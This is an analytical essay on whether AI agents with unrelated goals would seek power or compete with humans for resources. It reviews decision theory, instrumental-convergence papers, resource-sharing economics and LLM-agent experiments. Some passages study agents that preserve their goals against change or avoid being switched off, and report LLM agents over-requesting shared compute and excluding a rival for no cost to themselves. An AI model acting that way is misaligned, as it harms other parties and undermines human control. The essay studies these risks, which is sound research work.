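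The way functional decision theory handles cooperation has led some people to hope that a superintelligence following it would treat weaker agents generously, perhaps by leaving humanity a few stars. The theory tells an agent to choose as if it were deciding what its own reasoning will produce wherever that reasoning matters, including in other agents' predictions of it. In Newcomb's problem, the standard illustration, a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box, containing a thousand dollars, untouched. An agent that follows the theory leaves the thousand behind if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. For similar reasons, two such agents can cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma that they play only once, provided each one's choice depends on how the other decides.

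This hope is mistaken because the agent cooperates as a strategy, not out of a cooperative character. In Newcomb's problem, it gives up the thousand dollars because getting the million depends on it. If the predictor had filled the closed box in any case, the agent would take both boxes. It would also defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" painted on it, unless it expected to meet enough others who would punish it for taking advantage of rocks. A weaker party can get cooperation from such an agent only by making its own behaviour depend on what the agent will actually do.

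That is hard to arrange. Suppose Alice has Bob locked in a cell, and he promises her half of everything he acquires if she lets him out. Let *r* be the probability that she releases a Bob who would keep this promise, and *s* the probability that she releases one who would break it. If everything he could acquire is worth 1 to him, keeping the promise is worth *r*/2 and breaking it is worth *s*. So he does better as someone who keeps it only if *r* is more than twice *s*. If Alice can't tell the two kinds of Bob apart, she releases both equally often, so he gains nothing by being honest. He also gains a lot by looking honest when he isn't.

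Alice needs only a slight ability to read Bob if he promises her a smaller share. If he offers 1%, he keeps his word as long as *s* is less than 99% of *r*. But if he can study her well enough to establish that her decision didn't depend on his intentions, *r* and *s* are equal, and he has no reason to give her even the smallest share. People who could read an advanced AI system's intentions reliably enough to make such a deal could probably also build one that would help them without a deal. Someone who cares about Alice might pay Bob to spare her, but then her safety depends on that person's goodwill and not on Bob's theory of decision-making.

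### Power without known goals

The discussion so far has assumed that Bob wants what Alice has. Tarsney examines how far we can predict that an agent will seek power without knowing anything about its goals. He imagines an agent moving through a decision tree to one of a finite number of outcomes. The tree branches wherever the agent makes a choice or a chance event occurs. From any position in the tree, different strategies lead to different lotteries, which assign a probability to each outcome. The agent has more power in a position where it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

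To represent our ignorance, Tarsney draws the agent's payoffs at random. The draw must not favour any outcome over another or rule out any pattern of payoffs, and it must produce an agent that cares about something. He assumes nothing else about the draw. He then offers the agent two positions and asks which it will choose, under several definitions of "a wider range".

| How the stronger position compares with the weaker one | What the agent does |
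|---|---|
| It offers all the same lotteries and some others | More likely to choose the stronger |
| Its range extends further in every direction | Chooses the stronger with probability 1 |
| It offers all the same lotteries and some others, after swapping some outcomes | At least as likely to choose the stronger |
| Its range extends further in every direction, after swapping some outcomes | More likely to choose the stronger |

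The first row roughly covers survival, because a dead agent has only one lottery left, and a living agent can usually get the same lottery by doing nothing. It also covers free information, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. If money or energy helps with every possible goal, acquiring them falls under the second row, and the agent will even take some risk to get them. Tarsney admits that this requires considerable idealisation.

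Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so the first two rows rarely apply. The last two apply more often because they compare the width of the ranges, which need not contain the same outcomes. But extra options don't always make a position more likely to be chosen. In one of his examples, the first position gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The second lets the agent choose between a lottery with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and one with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we swap outcomes 1 and 2, the second position offers everything the first does and more. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 chooses the first position, and an agent with the reverse preference chooses the second. The two preferences are equally likely, so the positions are equally likely to be chosen despite the extra option.

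Other pairs of positions can't be ranked at all. In a version of Tarsney's example with four possible outcomes, an agent in the first position can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. An agent in the second position can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/6 each.

| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
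|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants the power to prevent the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants the power to promote the one good outcome. The position a random agent probably chooses therefore depends on which kind of agent the draw tends to produce, and we can't infer that from our ignorance about its goals. Tarsney concludes that no complete ranking of positions, by power or anything else, can predict the choice correctly for every permitted way of drawing the goals. Seizing Alice's orchard might give Bob a better chance of one thing he wants but expose him to something he wants to avoid. If so, we have to know more about his goals before we can say whether he is likely to seize it.

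Tarsney concedes a large exception. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and no agent can do better than that, whatever its goals. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, so an agent with a good chance of getting it will be tempted unless its prospects are already excellent or the attempt would require large sacrifices. But in a world where many agents hold power and even the strongest can't hope to dominate the rest, he thinks we may learn relatively little from the general tendency to seek power. Similarly, in the fruit example, trade holds between agents of comparable strength. Alice can rely least on either trade or Tarsney's doubts when Bob can expect to take everything.

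Seeking power also doesn't always mean taking it from someone else. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any one of them could get any topping by asking. Each has absolute power over the order, and the others' power doesn't reduce it. He thinks power becomes at least partly competitive once people want different things and won't give way.

### Is power worth pursuing?

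Another objection is that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help with many goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. He therefore separates two claims that he thinks are conflated in Bostrom's thesis. The first is that power and resources would be valuable to most agents that had them. The second is that it would be rational for most agents to pursue them, which also depends on the costs, the chance of failure and the alternatives.

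To examine the second claim, Gallow also gives an agent random desires, but he assumes that how much it wants one outcome is independent of how much it wants another. He then proves that, for any two complete plans, the agent is as likely to prefer the first as the second. With more than two options, it is more likely to choose some than others. The agent is somewhat biased towards plans that leave less to chance, because it is more likely to like or dislike them strongly. It is also biased towards early choices that allow more choices later, and in many situations towards keeping its present desires.

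None of these is a bias towards resources or power as such. Developing a new technology, for example, may leave more to chance, and having more choices later doesn't necessarily make an agent safe. Gallow imagines an agent that can either end the game and stay alive for certain, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Because playing opens up more possible plans, the agent is biased towards playing, even though it has a one in six chance of dying each time.

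The result about pairs of plans still allows some first steps to be more likely than others, because many plans can begin with the same step. If Bob has ten plans, each equally likely to be his favourite, and nine of them start with seizing Alice's orchard, there is a 90% chance that he seizes it. In an online discussion of his paper, Gallow accepted that an early step that leaves more choices open is favoured because more plans include it. But he added that those plans may also be less predictable, which counts against them, and that he had no idea which bias would be stronger in the case under discussion.

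Tarsney's results are more favourable partly because he allows two choices to lead to the same outcome. Gallow thinks real agents may care about how they reach an outcome, so he treats "Bob has ten apples after robbing Alice" and "Bob has ten apples after buying them" as different outcomes. Two choices then never offer the same lottery, so the first two rows of the table above can't apply. Tarsney accepts that an agent might dislike seeking power in itself, and that we then couldn't be certain of its choice. He replies that if we know nothing about the agent, it is just as likely to be attracted to power for its own sake, so it may still be more likely to choose the more powerful position.

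Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed. In Gallow's simplest case, an agent that keeps its desires can choose between two prizes, while an agent that changes them is sure to choose the first. If the agent's payoffs for these three results all come from the same distribution, there is a 2/3 chance that the best result involves keeping its desires. But *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) denies that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that has abandoned a goal isn't failing to pursue any goal it still has. If Bob didn't need to stop Alice from changing his goals, he would have one less reason to fear her. The argument is less reassuring about the moment before the change, when Bob still has the old goal and can foresee that changing it will make success less likely.

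Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that an agent could pursue some power without pursuing enough to ruin everyone else. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. He also doubts that counting possible goals can teach us much. Alex Turner and colleagues proved that, in a certain class of models, most ways of assigning rewards favour keeping options open, and they inferred that most agents would avoid being switched off. Thorstad replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same counting argument implies that most agents will go there. Either this is an easy way to keep agents out of trouble, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland is much like being switched off, and we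 can't predict what it will do by counting states.

Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, argues that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, three philosophers who had written about the risk of AI destroying humanity, haven't shown that extremely powerful systems would enter destructive conflict with people. In replies to their critics in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the three are sympathetic to the idea that an AI might want power without wanting it enough to cause extinction. They compare this to a state that seeks power but doesn't obliterate all its competitors, perhaps because it gives at least modest weight to the welfare of people in other countries. They regard the exact force of convergence arguments as still under investigation.

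But neither the state nor the bank customer is indifferent. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. These examples give reasons to doubt that future agents will be indifferent, but they don't show what an indifferent agent would do. Such an agent holds back only when interfering isn't worth it. Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to fetch someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources or develop new technology would only delay the milk. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model leaves out this restraint because it counts only the final state. But the restraint protects Alice only while she is out of the way. If the shortest route to the shop runs through her garden, the agent's hurry gives it a reason to trample her flowers.

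## When does a shared resource create competition?

Bostrom's superintelligence and Gallow's milk-fetching agent are both indifferent to everyone else, but they differ in how soon they have enough, which largely determines how strongly they compete for a shared resource. The effect is easiest to see with two agents that have separate goals and are connected only by a limit on their combined use of the resource.

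### Two agents and one limit

Suppose Alice and Bob draw on a resource with capacity *C*. Alice uses *x*₁ units and Bob uses *x*₂. Each one's payoff depends only on their own use, so we can write the payoffs as *u*₁(*x*₁) and *u*₂(*x*₂). The limit is

*x*₁ + *x*₂ ≤ *C*

Imagine a landlord who divides the capacity so that the total payoff is as large as possible. If Alice and Bob can both have all they want, an extra unit is worth nothing. If they can't, the landlord hands out everything. Moving a small amount *ε* from Bob to Alice then changes the total by about *ε*(*u*₁′ − *u*₂′), where *u*′ is an agent's marginal payoff, the rate at which its payoff rises with its use. At the best division, no such move helps in either direction. If both agents get something, their marginal payoffs must therefore be equal:

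*u*₁′(*x*₁) = *u*₂′(*x*₂) = *λ*

If the capacity grows by *ε*, the total payoff rises by about *λε*, whoever gets the extra. So *λ* is the shadow price.

For example, let each agent's payoff from using *x* units be 12*x* − *x*². The marginal payoff is 12 − 2*x*, which falls to zero at 6 units, so each agent wants 6 units and gets a payoff of 36. If the capacity is 15 units, each agent uses 6, which leaves 3 unused. The shadow price is zero, and Alice would do no better if Bob moved out.

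These payoffs aren't strictly independent, because Bob could take 12 units and leave Alice with 3. But using 12 units would reduce his own payoff from 36 to 0. The payoffs are independent over the range of choices that either player has a reason to make.

With a capacity of 10, they can't both have 6. The best division gives each 5 units and a payoff of 35. The shadow price is 12 − 2 × 5 = 2, so an extra tenth of a unit would raise the total payoff by just under 0.2.

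If there is no landlord and Bob gets to the resource first, he takes 6 units and leaves 4. His payoff rises from 35 to 36, while Alice's falls from 35 to 32. Bob gains nothing from Alice's loss in itself, but he takes a unit that she needed more than he did. His goals are the same as before, but the change in capacity alone has made him, in effect, a competitor.

Adding the two payoffs assumes they are on a common scale. If we multiplied Bob's payoffs by 100, the landlord would give him almost 6 units and Alice about 4, and the shadow price would rise from 2 to almost 4. But the shadow price would still be zero at any capacity of 12 or more, because rescaling Bob's payoffs doesn't change how much he wants. So whether the limit binds depends only on how much the agents want and how much is available, while the size of the shadow price also depends on how we compare their payoffs.

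### What an agent gains if the other one leaves

The shadow price measures the value of a little more capacity. To see how much Bob reduces Alice's payoff, we have to compare her payoff with and without him. In the table, we assume that they split the capacity equally whenever there isn't enough for both.

| Capacity | Use by each | Payoff of each | Shadow price | Payoff if alone | Gain if the other leaves |
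|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6 | 36 | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 35 | 2 | 36 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 27 | 6 | 36 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 20 | 9 |

At a capacity of 10, the limit binds but has little effect. If Bob left, Alice would use only one of his 5 units, and her payoff would rise by about 3%. At a capacity of 2, his leaving would raise her payoff by 82%.

Now suppose each agent's payoff is *x*, so that every unit is worth the same. At a capacity of 10, each agent gets 5, and either could get 10 by removing the other. The shadow price is 1, which is lower than in the first example, yet the agents have much more reason to get rid of each other. This is because the shadow price is the value of only the next small amount of the resource. In the first example, that value falls from 2 to 0 as Alice goes from 5 units to 6, whereas here it stays at 1.

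Raising capacity from 10 to 15 also has opposite effects in the two cases. The gain from removing the other agent falls from 1 to 0 if payoffs are 12*x* − *x*², but rises from 5 to 7.5 if they are *x*. Agents who always benefit from more don't become more peaceful as the resource grows, because each gains more by taking the other's share.

The same difference affects their willingness to fight. Suppose a fight destroys none of the resource and the loser gets nothing. With a capacity of 10, an agent whose payoff is *x* prefers fighting to an equal split if its chance of winning is above 50%. An agent whose payoff is 12*x* − *x*² needs a chance above 35/36, or about 97%, because an equal split already gives it almost everything it could want, and it would lose all of that if it lost the fight.

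Many goals are between these examples. An agent might always benefit from more of the resource, but by less and less. One such payoff is *x*/(1 + *x*), which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. The limit now binds at every capacity, since each agent would always use more if it could. With a capacity of 10, removing the other raises an agent's payoff from 0.83 to 0.91. With a capacity of 1,000, the gain is only about 0.001. An indifferent agent would then leave the other alone if the downsides of interfering outweighed this gain, which is about a thousandth of the payoff's upper bound.

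A small positive shadow price gives an agent a reason to compete for a resource only if taking it would set back the agent's goals less than having it would help them. This holds even if Bostrom is right that the shadow price is almost never zero for a powerful agent. Agents with separate goals compete over a resource only when its limit is binding, and how hard they compete depends on how much their goals would still benefit from more of it.

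### Charging for the resource

The landlord can also make Alice's and Bob's decisions separate again by charging a price. With a capacity of 10, let the price be 2 per unit, equal to the shadow price. Alice then chooses *x* to maximise

12*x* − *x*² − 2*x* = 10*x* − *x*²

She and Bob each do best by using 5 units. They use exactly 10 units between them, although neither needs to know the limit, the other's plans or that the other exists. Once the price is fixed, each one's payoff depends only on their own use.

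Alice and Bob each pay 10 and are left with 25. If the landlord gives each a fixed refund of 10, they are back at 35, but the refund must not depend on how much they use. If the landlord instead returned half of the total takings to each of them, Alice would get back half of every payment she made. She would act as if the price were 1 and ask for 5.5 units. Bob would do the same, and together they would ask for more than the connection can carry.

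The price must be set correctly, and the correct price depends on everyone's goals. If a third tenant with the same payoffs moved in, the correct price would rise from 2 to about 5.3. With the correct price, Alice can ignore Bob when deciding how much to use, but not when deciding whether she wants him as a neighbour. If he left, she could use her 6 units without causing a shortage, so the price would fall to zero. If the charge isn't refunded, her payoff would rise from 25 to 36, a gain of 11, compared with 1 if there were no charge.

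Prices work less well when the agents can never have enough. If each agent's payoff equals the amount *x* it receives, it buys without limit at any price below 1 and buys nothing at any price above 1. At a price of exactly 1, it doesn't care how much it gets. The agents' problems are separate, but the price no longer determines how to divide the resource.

The landlord may not know the right price either. One solution is an auction in which each agent bids money and receives a share of the resource in proportion to its bid. The price per unit is the total bid divided by the capacity. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) summarises the theory: agents divide the resource efficiently if they treat the price as given, but can lose up to a quarter of the value they could have had if they take into account that their own bids raise it.

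In the worked example, agents who took the price as given would bid 10 each, making the price 2. Agents who anticipate their effect on the price would bid 5 each, making it 1. They still get 5 units each, because they are identical. But each agent's best bid now depends on the other's, so their payoffs are no longer separate. The effect shrinks in a larger market. With *N* identical agents, the price is a fraction 1/*N* below the shadow price, so with 100 agents it is 1% below it. Someone buying electricity in a large city can come close to neutrality towards the other customers in this sense, even though they all draw on the same supply.

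### Limits that apply over time

So far each agent has made one choice about how much to use. For agents that act repeatedly, the counterpart is a weakly coupled Markov decision process, which consists of several processes linked only by the resources they share. Meuleau, Hauskrecht and colleagues (1998) studied planning problems of this kind in *Solving Very Large Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*. Each task in their model has its own states and rewards, and resources spent on one task never change the state of another, so the tasks have the transition independence described earlier. The model limits how much all the tasks together can use at each step and how much they can use in total. Without these limits, a planner could solve each task on its own.

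Their main example is an air campaign in which the tasks are targets, and the resources are weapons and the planes that carry them. For each target, they calculate how the value of the best plan changes with the number of weapons available. The value rises with each weapon up to a saturation point, after which the small increase in the chance of success is worth less than another weapon costs. They then assign the weapons one at a time, always to the target where the next weapon adds the most value, and stop when no weapons are left or another would add no value.

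We can divide Alice and Bob's capacity in the same way. The first unit is worth 11 to each of them, the second 9, and the next four 7, 5, 3 and 1. A seventh would lower each one's payoff by 1. With a capacity of 10, the units run out when each of them has 5. With a capacity of 15, the process stops after 12 units because neither of them wants a seventh.

Even this weak connection makes exact planning much harder. A plan for one target has to account for the state of every other target, because those targets might need the same weapons later. Meuleau and colleagues found the exact optimum for 5 targets and 50 weapons in about 10 minutes. Adding one target and 10 weapons increased the time to as much as 6 hours, and anything larger was impractical. Their approximate method, which relies on the separate solutions, handled 1,000 targets, 10,000 weapons and 100 planes in about 35 minutes.

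This model has a single planner who wants the highest total, so nobody competes for weapons. If each target had its own commander who cared only about that target, the same limits on weapons and planes would give the commanders a reason to compete. They would have no reason to compete if there were enough of both for every target.

Time also makes it harder to tell whether a limit binds, because a stock that is large enough for a short plan may be too small for a longer one. Meuleau and colleagues distinguish resources that agents can reuse, such as machines in a factory, from those that they use up, such as raw materials. Suppose Alice and Bob share a store of 100 units of fuel, and each gets a payoff of 12*x* − *x*² from using *x* units in a day. Together they want 12 units a day, so the store is enough for eight days, when they want 96 units, but not for ten, when they want 120. Over ten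 days, the best plan gives each of them 5 units a day, and the shadow price is again 2. If they plan to stay that long, every unit Bob burns leaves less for Alice even on the first day, when the store holds 100 units and they want only 12.

Two agents can also compete for a resource that has spare capacity on average, because their needs can vary. In the example with a reusable capacity of 15, each agent might want 6 units on a normal day and 12 on a busy one, with an independent one in ten chance of a busy day. Together they would want 13.2 units on average, which is below the capacity. But if either is busy, they would want at least 18, so demand would exceed capacity on 19% of days.

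### Experiments with language-model agents

Researchers have recently tested how agents built from language models behave when they share a resource. These experiments can test whether a limited resource creates rivalry only if the agents have separate goals and want the resource for unrelated reasons. If the instructions or the scoring already make the agents rivals, the results show only how they handle rivalry.

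Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, directly varied how many agents a resource could serve, from one to six. In each round, seven agents chose whether to request it. Each agent used a small language model to predict the number of requests from the numbers in recent rounds, and a separate program converted the prediction into a probability of making a request. In the more elaborate versions, the agents learned how far to follow or oppose their model's prediction, and some also formed groups with similar tendencies.

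When the resource could serve only one agent, the most elaborate population overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds. When capacity was plentiful, overload was close to zero. Johnson compared these populations with simple agents that each make a request with probability *C*/7. By the binomial formula, such agents overload the resource in about 26% of rounds when the capacity is 1 and 34% when it is 6. The elaborate populations therefore did much worse than the simple one when the resource was scarce and better when it was plentiful. The advantage switched when capacity was about half the number of agents. Johnson found the same with 11 and 15 agents. This is partly because the seven agents in the elaborate populations usually split into two groups of three and one agent on its own, and three agents who make requests together fit within a capacity of 4 but not a capacity of 2.

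The scoring linked these agents' payoffs, although nobody told them to compete and they didn't know the capacity. If requests were within the capacity, each agent that made a request gained a point and each agent that held back lost one. If requests exceeded the capacity, the scores were reversed. An agent could lose a point for not using a resource that nobody else needed.

The scores also don't measure success in getting the resource. At a capacity of 1, the agents that tended to follow their model's prediction won in 84.2% of rounds. An agent can win an overloaded round only by staying away from the resource, so these agents must have won mostly that way. The experiment shows that adaptive agents can overload a scarce resource without any instruction to compete, but the agents had no tasks of their own that required it.

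Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested agents with more nearly separate goals in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. Their five agents produced images, text, video, code and speech on a shared server with a capacity of 20 units of computing power. In each round, an agent could request between 2 and 8 units, and the quality of its work rose with the amount it received. If the requests added up to more than 20, each agent received its request multiplied by (20/total)². If all five agents requested 8 units, the total would be 40 and each would receive only 2, half of what they would get by requesting 4 each.

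The penalty doesn't remove the incentive to ask for too much. If the other four agents request 4 each, an agent that raises its own request from 4 to 8 receives about 5.6, while each of the others drops to about 2.8. An agent gets more computing power by requesting 8 than by requesting any smaller amount, whatever the others do. As in the network game, each agent has a dominant action that leaves everyone worse off when they all choose it.

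The agents didn't have purely separate goals, because their instructions also asked them to avoid overloading the server. Huang and colleagues tried three versions of the instructions: one put the agent's own task first, one put avoiding overload first, and one gave no order of priority. The last two led to less overload than the first, but none of the three ended it, even though the agents received a report on the server after every round. Some agents kept their requests high and left it to the others to cut back. Each version was run only three times, for five rounds each. The results suggest that a binding limit can set agents with different tasks against each other, but they don't show that the conflict would stop without one, because the server never had enough capacity to satisfy everyone.

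In another of their experiments, three agents, A, B and C, shared one processor. Each had a job with a 6-hour stage and a 4-hour stage. The three jobs needed 30 hours in total, but only 20 were available at a low price, and no agent could afford a stage at the high price with its own funds. An agent that had just finished a stage could move one of the others to the front of the queue. Each agent's goal was to finish both stages while spending as little as possible.

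If nobody changed the queue, all three agents would complete their first stage, which takes 18 hours, but none would complete its second. In four of the six runs, A moved C ahead of B. When changing the queue was free, A and C tended to take turns and use up all 20 cheap hours, so both finished and B did not. In one run, A's stated reason was to create an ally. In another, A judged that its own profit would be the same either way but that the move "introduces instability for my competitors at no cost to me". By the earlier test this isn't hostility, since A gave up nothing to hurt B. But it shows that other agents have little protection when an indifferent agent can harm them for free. Charging 80 dollars to change the queue made A and C shut B out less often.

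Agents that share a resource can also cooperate. In the auction experiments by Yao and colleagues, two agents bid for shares of a resource worth 2 to each of them. In equilibrium, each bids 0.5 and receives half the resource, worth 1, for a net payoff of 0.5. When told to maximise their payoff for the current round only, the agents ended up at this equilibrium. When their instructions covered ten rounds and included advice on cooperation, they lowered their bids together. If both bid 0.1, for example, each would still receive half the resource, but with a net payoff of 0.9.

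These agents wanted the resource for themselves and weren't told to defeat each other. But they were given very explicit advice to match low bids and punish high ones, with an explanation that everyone would gain if they all bid less. When the instructions covered several rounds without this advice, the agents changed their actions only slowly. Agents in larger groups who could see only the total of the others' actions behaved erratically and didn't reach the cooperative outcome, even though the total was all they needed to calculate their payoffs.

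It also matters whether we count the owner. When the two bidders cooperate, they pay the owner 0.2 instead of 1 but get no more of the resource than before. They gain at the owner's expense, and the resource is just as scarce.

*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, created the rivalry through its instructions, which told the agents in a debate that they were in a zero-sum game with one winner and that the system would remove the loser. Another language model then rated their contributions for boasting, inflammatory language, personal attacks and flattery. With four agents working on open-ended research questions, the average score for this behaviour rose from 0.25 in an ordinary debate to 1.15 in the competitive one. On questions with a definite answer, it rose only from 0.07 to 0.19. When a neutral judge commented on the quality of the work after each round,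 the score on the research questions fell from 1.15 to 0.55.

The agents in the ordinary debate hardly competed, but they were working on the same question and so had a common goal. That made them closer to partners than to neutral agents, so their behavior doesn't show that agents leave each other alone when nothing is scarce.

### What evidence would settle the dispute?

A direct test would compare how agents with separate goals behave when there is enough of the shared resource for all of them and when there isn't. None of these experiments does this, although some could with a small change.

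| Experiment | Source of the conflict | Change that would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson | Scores depend on the total number of requests | Capacity for all seven agents |
| Huang and colleagues, shared server | Every agent does better work with more computing power | Capacity of 40 |
| Huang and colleagues, processor queue | Three jobs need 30 cheap hours and there are 20 | 30 cheap hours |
| Yao and colleagues, auction | Every extra share is worth as much as the last | Goals that a limited amount can satisfy |
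| Ma and colleagues | Only one agent can win | Different instructions |

The worked example suggests a sharper test. Give each of two agents a task and a payoff that depends only on its own use of the resource. Split the capacity equally by default, but let each agent pay to disconnect the other. The instructions shouldn't mention rivals, winning or cooperation. An indifferent agent that understands its situation would pay up to the following amounts:

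| Capacity | Payoff 12*x* − *x*² | Payoff *x* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 15 | 0 | 7.5 |

If agents followed this pattern, the limit and their goals would be enough to explain their competition. If they paid to disconnect each other even at a capacity of 15 with the first payoff, something else would be responsible, such as fear of later interference or a habit of treating other agents as rivals. If they refused to pay even small amounts with the second payoff, they might be giving some weight to each other's success, and so not be indifferent. The experimenters would also have to vary the wording of the instructions, since it had such a large effect on how Yao and colleagues' agents behaved.

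Because the experimenter chooses the payoffs in this test, even a clear result wouldn't settle how soon the goals of future agents will be satisfied. To study that, researchers could give an agent an ordinary task and more of a resource than it needs, then measure how much it takes after its performance has stopped improving noticeably. An agent like Gallow's would stop taking the resource at that point, while one like Bostrom's paperclip maker would keep taking more. Bostrom's argument is about agents that can acquire more with almost no effort, so the study should mainly test whether the agent's use levels off or keeps growing as the effort of taking more approaches zero.

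## Do agents with unrelated goals gain by limiting each other's options?

If Bob stops in a narrow doorway to read a letter, Alice can't get through. She has fewer options while he stands there, even though he hasn't used up anything she needs. The argument that indifferent agents become competitors also requires that an agent usually benefits when others can do less. *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions* (Harris and Suo, 2022) reports experiments in which two simulated agents with unrelated goals move around a grid. Positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other. How far this result applies to neutral agents depends on what the simulated agents' goals were about.

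### Measuring options without knowing the goal

To compare the options that two positions offer, we need a measure that doesn't depend on one particular goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines such a measure as how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many goals it might have. The paper calls this POWER to distinguish it from the everyday word. Harris explains the idea with an agent that knows it will have some goal later, but not which one, and must decide where to wait.

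A goal here is a reward function *R*, which gives every state a number. Let *V*(*s*) be the largest total reward the agent can collect from state *s*, where a reward *t* steps ahead counts for *γ*ᵗ of its value. The discount factor *γ* is between 0 and 1, and a higher value means a more far-sighted agent. Then

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

where the average is over the possible reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) means that the agent gets no credit for where it already is, and the factor in front turns the total into a weighted average reward per step.

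Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent that can never leave its state has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward. An agent that can either stay or move to one other state and remain there will pick the better of the two, so its POWER is 2/3. If the agent can stay in any of *n* states, all one step apart, its POWER is *n*/(*n* + 1). But if the agent in the two-state case had to return immediately after each visit to the second state, its POWER would be only about 0.58 at *γ* = 0.99, because a far-sighted agent's POWER depends mostly on which states it can stay in.

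On a grid, a short-sighted agent has the most POWER at junctions, where it can reach many cells at once. A far-sighted agent has the most POWER near the centre of the grid, where every cell is a short distance away.

A position can have more POWER than another even when most goals favour the other. Suppose one position is worth 10 to one goal in ten and nothing to the rest, while another is worth 0.5 to every goal. The first has the higher average, 1 against 0.5, but nine goals in ten favour the second. Turner and colleagues give an example in which seeking POWER is a detour for most goals. Tarsney points out that theorems of this kind also assume that the agent maximises a discounted sum of separate rewards, which an agent need not do.

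The definition also doesn't mention other agents. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but add that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why seeking POWER disempowers other agents. Thorstad thinks the step from seeking POWER to disempowering others needs more argument. Following Gallow, he notes that disempowering people might reduce an agent's own options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

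### Two agents on a grid

With two agents, how well one can do from a state depends on how the other behaves. We could assume that they play a Nash equilibrium, but a game can have several equilibria, and these may give different values of POWER. Harris and Suo avoid the problem by letting their agents, H and A, learn in a fixed order:

1. They draw a reward function for H and another for A.
2. H learns its best policy, a rule that picks a move in every state, while A moves at random.
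3. They freeze H's policy, and A learns its best policy against it.
4. They calculate how well each agent does from every state, then average over many draws.

H represents a human, and A represents an AI system that learns so much faster that H's policies barely change while A adapts. H's POWER therefore measures how well those policies work once A has adapted to them.

The smallest experiment used a 3×3 grid. Each agent could be in any of nine cells, so there were 9 × 9 = 81 joint states. The agents moved at the same time and could share a cell, so neither could block the other.

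When both agents had the same reward function, they had equal POWER in every state, so the correlation between their POWERs across the 81 states was 1. H had slightly more POWER in a corner with A at the centre (0.921) than at the centre with A in a corner (0.914). A shared H's goals and could adapt to H's policy, so A's freedom of movement was worth more to H than H's own.

Harris and Suo then drew the two reward functions independently. H now had the most POWER when it was at the centre and A was in a corner. A's POWER barely depended on where H was. The correlation between their POWERs fell to about −0.5, although the correlation between their goals was zero. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

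The experiments also covered intermediate cases, where the agents had identical goals with some probability and unrelated goals otherwise. That probability equals the correlation between their goals, and it had to reach about 0.2 before the POWER correlation rose to zero.

### Blocking a corridor

The next experiments used a maze with 31 cells, which gives 961 joint states. The goals were always unrelated, but Harris and Suo varied how far-sighted the agents were and whether they could share a cell. The table shows the correlation between the agents' POWERs.

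| | Short-sighted (*γ* = 0.1) | Far-sighted (*γ* = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents may share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Agents may not share a cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

Forbidding overlap brought the short-sighted agents' interests slightly closer together. When the agents could share a cell, H had more POWER with A right next to it in a corridor (0.680) than with A at a junction (0.653). Under the new rule, A blocked H's way in the corridor, and H had less POWER with A there (0.640) than with A at the junction (0.651). A also had less POWER when the two were adjacent, so being adjacent was now worse for both agents, which made the correlation less negative.

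For far-sighted agents the rule had the opposite effect. The maze has a dead-end corridor at the upper right, and an agent at its entrance can trap the other inside. H had unusually little POWER in the two cells where A could trap it. A had its highest POWER in those same states, when it was two steps from blocking the corridor. This pattern appeared fairly abruptly as *γ* rose above about 0.9.

A's POWER was higher when it could still choose whether to block H than when it was already doing so. In a reply to a reader, Harris explained that A has to stand at the mouth of the corridor to trap H, which means giving up its own options. A preferred to keep its own options, but it valued being able to take away H's.

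### Unrelated goals about the same facts

According to a footnote to the maze experiments, Harris and Suo drew a separate reward for every joint state, so each agent's reward depended on both positions. This changes how we should read all of these results. Whenever A moved, H faced a completely different set of rewards in the cells around it. It is as if Alice wanted to be in the kitchen when Bob was in the hall but in the garden when he was in the kitchen, and Bob had equally detailed, unrelated wishes about the same combinations.

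These agents were indifferent to each other's success and had uncorrelated goals, but their payoffs were not independent. The payoffs weren't even separable, for the same reason as in the large games with random payoffs described earlier.

In a simplified version, this can produce a negative correlation without any blocking. Suppose the agents look only one step ahead, H can reach two cells, and A can reach *a* cells. H learned while A moved at random, so H picks the cell with the better average reward over A's *a* possible positions. A knows which cell H will pick and takes the best of its own *a* rewards. Because A's rewards are unrelated to H's, A's choice is no better for H than a random one.

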